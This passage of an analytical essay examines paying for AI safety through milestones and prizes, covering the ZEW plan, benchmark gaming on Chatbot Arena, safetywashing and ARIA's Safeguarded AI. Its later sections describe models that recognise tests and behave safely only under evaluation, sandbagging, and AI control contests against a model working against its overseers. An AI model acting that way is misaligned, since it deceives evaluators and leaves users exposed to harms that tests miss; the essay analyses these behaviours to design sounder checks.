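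| Audit of a new AI model | AI developer | Yes, but it may prefer a lenient auditor | Mainly the public |
| Detector of hidden goals in AI models | AI developer | Hardly, because confirmed cases are scarce | Potentially everyone |

A purchase commitment would suit the voice detector fairly well. A bank that loses money to fraud has a reason to drop a detector that does not work, so its decision to keep paying is useful evidence that the detector works. An AI developer's decision to keep paying its auditor is much weaker evidence that the auditor does good work, and might even count against the auditor.

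Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, on the grounds that financial dependence undermines oversight. If the fund picked the assessors, a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. The fund would need its own way to judge assessors, since sales figures would not show how good they were. It could, for instance, check whether they had missed faults that appeared after release.

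## Proposals and prizes that pay for AI safety

If teams work towards whatever a milestone measures, a funder could make safety the milestone. A purchase commitment for safety tools leaves buyers to judge them, and some buyers would prefer a lenient product. Under a milestone contract or a prize, the funder can judge the result itself. *Safe AI Made in the EU*, by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) of the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, proposes in detail that the European Union pay AI developers fixed sums for reaching safety targets.

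### The ZEW plan

Rehse and colleagues propose rewarding AI safety to address a market failure. A developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable model but bears only a fraction of the harm that an unsafe one causes. EU law already bans or penalises some unsafe AI, but the EU's innovation programmes mostly reward capability and adoption.

The EU would set a series of milestones, each harder than the last and with a larger reward. One might be based on how often a model's statements are correct when a user asks for accuracy. The first developer to reach a milestone would collect the reward, and the rest could compete for the next one. Firms and universities could enter with any technique, and the EU might require them to publish their models.

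Rehse and colleagues hope that milestones will do for safety what "scaling laws" did for capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Investors put up billions of dollars partly because developers could show them a predictable path to better models. The plan would pay developers to look for a similar path for safety, though nobody knows whether one exists.

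To check a milestone, "challengers" would try to make the model misbehave and "validators" would judge whether they had succeeded. This is called red teaming. A fixed test would be easier to game. If it looked for forbidden words, a developer could train its model to express the same dangerous content in other words. Rehse and colleagues expect a group of challengers with different methods to be harder to fool. The AI Cyber Challenge, which tested each repair against attacks from all seven teams, supports this expectation.

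A model that refuses every request would pass any such test, so the plan adds a second measure, output quality, and suggests taking it from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

The EU would also have to decide how much to pay. Developers know roughly what a milestone would cost them but have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues propose asking a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete, and how much they would pay for some GPUs. Each developer would then buy the GPUs at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar reward.

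Suppose developer A needs €5 million and values the GPUs at €1 million, while developer B needs €20 million and values them at €3 million. If A claims to need €20 million, it pays B's price of €3 million for the GPUs and loses €2 million. This loss can deter A from lying only if A has to buy the GPUs, which Rehse and colleagues call ideal but do not insist on. Even then, A may gain by lying. If its answer raised the reward by €10 million and it had a 30% chance of winning, the lie would add €3 million to its expected reward, more than the €2 million loss.

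The survey could also tempt developers to understate the reward they need. By claiming to need only €5 million, B would get GPUs worth €3 million to it for €1 million, though it would risk lowering the reward it hoped to win. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude. Their advice to set rewards on the high side when in doubt is probably more dependable than the survey.

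Paying only the first developer to reach the standard also creates a race, which the EU could weaken by paying every developer that reaches it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds in a theoretical model that rewarding developers who take safety precautions can speed up development while keeping their choices safe, though this helps only if the precautions are adequate.

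### Chatbot Arena as a measure of quality

Rehse and colleagues called Chatbot Arena "a pretty robust measure" and thought developers would find it difficult to game. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If one model's score is d points above another's, its chance of winning a vote, leaving ties aside, is

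1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead on Chatbot Arena means winning 64% of the time. By 2025 the scores mattered a great deal to AI developers. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were using them to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

In April 2025, four months after the ZEW plan appeared, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417, as Willison's *Llama 4* records. That score put it second on LMArena's leaderboard, but Meta released a different version for download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer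 that the model was customised to please voters. The rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. When LMArena tested the public version, several older models beat it, AI News reported.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of the site covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Google tested 10 versions, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the auditors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

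Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the advantage. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated private testing, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

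LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena adds that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer may test privately if the site has room.

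A developer that can choose which score to publish can pick one that is high by chance, although LMArena is right about the simulation and the margins do overlap. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high, which would imply winning 53% of votes against an equally good model. New votes would correct this error, but not the advantage from deliberately choosing the version that voters like best, because that version really does win more votes. LMArena sees this choice as helping developers find their best models, which is fair if the funder wants what voters like.

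The audit also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the leaderboard itself. The two rankings normally agree closely, but they may not for a model trained on Arena data.

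LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label.

For the ZEW plan, the Llama 4 episode is more worrying than the statistical dispute. A developer could send a cautious model to the red team and a charming one to the leaderboard, then collect a reward without offering customers a model that does well on both tests. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the same weights in both tests and in the product. The leaderboard is also a poor basis for a fixed target because it ranks models against one another, so a model can drop in rank without getting worse.

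### Safety tests that measure capability

Even an honest score on a safety test may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models do well on such tests simply because they are more capable. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between the models, which accounted for 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer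 model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
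| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with capability, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability more closely than many tests designed to measure it. About half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability.

This is a serious problem for the ZEW plan's own example, factual correctness. Suppose the milestone is 80% on a test of truthfulness, the leading model scores 70%, and its developer is already training a larger model that will score 82% without any work on safety. The EU would then pay for a product the developer was going to sell anyway. Users benefit from more accurate answers, but they are willing to pay for them, so there is less need for a public reward.

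The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly but always gives its confidence as 100%, while another answers 70% correctly and always gives its confidence as 70%. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The first model gets 0.05 and the second 0.21, so a funder that paid for a low Brier score would reward the model that overstates its confidence. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, would favour the second model. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error.

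The models in the study ranged from very small to fairly large, and all are now old. Today's leading models are closer in capability, so differences in capability may explain less of the variation in their test scores. Ren and colleagues also stress that a low correlation with capability does not make a test good.

A funder could give every team the same open model and pay for making it safer without making it less useful. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule voluntarily, because a popular test creates pressure to raise the score by any means. But a contract can enforce the rule, at least while teams are working on a model the funder supplied. It is harder to show that a method that works on that model will also work on a stronger one.

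### What safety prizes have bought

Prizes for AI safety have so far been small, and most have paid for ideas or tests instead of safer systems. The AI Alignment Prize, which began in 2017, rewarded written work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, its organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, called the first round a success. It drew more than 40 entries, and they tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. Later rounds drew only 37, 12 and 10 entries, even though the last one paid the most, $20,000. Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* names a lack of prestige and demands on the organisers' time as the main obstacles.

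In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, held a larger contest on how to train a model to report honestly what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Since nobody could test a finished solution, the judges looked for a counterexample, a situation in which the proposed method would fail. The centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that later entries had to address any counterexample the judges had already published. The test therefore got harder as the contest went on, but the centre still awarded prizes at its own discretion.

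The judges valued Holden Karnofsky's proposals at $15,000, but the centre could not pay him because he sat on its board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and did not expect his ideas to bring substantive progress on alignment. The prizes were a cheap way to attract new people to the problem and get them to understand it, though that is far from solving it.

SafeBench, a competition that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, paid for safety tests. Its prizes included three of $50,000, according to the centre's *$250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. The centre's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that eight of nearly a hundred entries won. One of the top prizes went to AgentDojo, which measures both how useful an AI agent is and how well it withstands attacks, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. A model could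 not win on such a test by refusing everything. Buying tests first makes sense for a funder that does not yet know how to define its milestones, though somebody still has to check that the tests do not simply measure capability.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in a contest on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They had given an open model a hidden trigger that changed its behaviour, and entrants had to find it. The organisers knew the answer, so they could judge entries objectively. A planted trigger may be easier to find than a fault that arises by accident, just as the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were an imperfect guide to real ones.

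*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes how Amazon combined grants with competition, funding ten university teams to build either automated attackers or coding assistants that could withstand them. Unlike a fixed benchmark, automated attackers can keep producing new tests.

These sums are small compared with ordinary grants. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for their Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications and chose 60 grantees in its first round. A $20,000 prize mostly attracts people who already have spare time.

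### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million for 2024 to 2027, shows how quickly a safety milestone can become outdated. ARIA originally wanted to keep powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. It planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for this.

In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked applicants to suggest their own milestones and measures, and to test existing tools for comparison. Applicants also had to predict how each measure would change, taking into account general progress in AI. This prediction is useful because a funder can use it to estimate how much of the improvement would happen without its money.

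ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, had come to expect many of the capabilities it sought to arrive soon by default. He told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA stopped the selection. It later dropped a planned round of funding for applications. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

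ARIA saved £18 million by stopping before it had signed a contract, but applicants had already had to write proposals of 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. If a funder often changes course in this way, good teams may stop applying.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the money to tools for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. She also thinks timely international agreement on the original approach has become less likely.

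ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (2026) offers £20 million for secure software with proofs that a computer can check. Three to six "blue teams" work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, then an independent red team attacks all the components for a week. In the last week, the blue teams study the results and agree on a new target with ARIA. The red team, which ARIA expects to pay £2 million to £3 million, can watch the work throughout.

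This arrangement follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give different jobs to different people, and it updates the target about six times a year. But a week is a short time to attack up to six systems. Short cycles may also discourage teams from attempting components that take much longer to verify. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, although AI should now make such work much faster. In December 2026, ARIA was still inviting blue teams on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, which did not yet list any winners.

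### The case for larger prizes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in safety. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney says he thinks a prize works best when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution and publicity adds to the reward. He warns that a poorly specified prize encourages teams to game it, and that even a good one discourages them from sharing early results. Intermediate prizes for published partial results would reduce the second problem.

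By these standards, Delaney's best candidate is technology for checking how data centres use their chips, such as a device that would let existing data centres run AI models but not train them. He also sees promise in AI control, which means supervising a model that may be working against its overseers. A contest could ask teams to use a weak model, within a fixed computing budget, to catch a stronger model's malicious actions. Delaney is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment itself. A panel could award a grand prize if its members agreed that someone had solved the problem, but he would rather reward smaller advances along the way.

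Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast should pay later. One reader replied that waiting helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the researchers do. If both can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to a team than £1 million today. The reader is right, and many teams would value the later prize even less because they need money for salaries now.

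In the comments on the forum version of *AI safety prizes*, a reader called Austin argued that enthusiasts overestimate the importance of a large prize fund and underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He favoured something like a Nobel Prize for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong answered that money can help a new prize acquire prestige. The history of the AI Alignment Prize fits Austin's view, as does the Royal Agricultural Society's experience that medals had more effect than cash. But a device for data centres would need a large experiment, which prestige will not pay for.

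### Systems that recognise a test

All of these schemes assume that a system behaves in the test as it will behave afterwards. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model could learn something similar in training without anybody intending it.

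AI developers have reported signs that their models can detect when they are being evaluated, and some models have written in their reasoning that they might be under test. A good result is harder to trust if the model recognised the test, though this does not prove that the model behaves worse elsewhere.

Suppose a team meets a milestone if its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. The model gives harmful answers to 10% of such requests in ordinary use, but it recognises 95% of the test requests as tests and answers all of those safely. Its measured rate is therefore 0.5%, and it passes. A larger test would not fix this, because even 30,000 requests would only narrow the estimate to between 0.4% and 0.6%, still far below the 10% rate in ordinary use.

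A model can also win a safety reward by deliberately answering badly, which is called sandbagging. The WMDP test gives a model a high score for lacking dangerous knowledge, so a sandbagging model would look safe. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* presents work on sandbagging by models that recognise a test. Its author, ndurner, took part in a safety contest that OpenAI held for its open model gpt-oss. The contest drew more than 600 entries, so prizes can at least encourage outsiders to look for sandbagging.

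Paying for a pass could make the problem worse. A team that fails the first attempt will naturally train its model on the red team's attacks. The model may become safer, or it may only learn what a red team's requests look like. A funder could forbid training on those attacks and keep some challengers in reserve for the final test. It could also copy test requests from real use, which would make the test harder for the model to recognise.

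The funder could also withhold part of the payment until it has checked what the model does after release. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 real dangerous requests would turn up about 100 harmful answers, which would expose the difference at once. The funder would need access to private conversations, perhaps through an independent auditor. This check would catch common failures, but not a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity to do serious damage. In that case, the funder could refuse to pay only after the damage had happened.

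Formal proofs avoid the difficulty for software. As Dalrymple points out, a proof has to cover every case, including those nobody thought to test, so it does not matter whether the AI that wrote the software knew it would be checked. ARIA also pays for a red team because, as its call acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete and real attacks may come from outside it. A team can specify which messages a firewall must block, but nobody has yet written a specification for an AI model that never deceives its users. For now, proofs can protect the software that a model writes but not people who rely on the model's advice.
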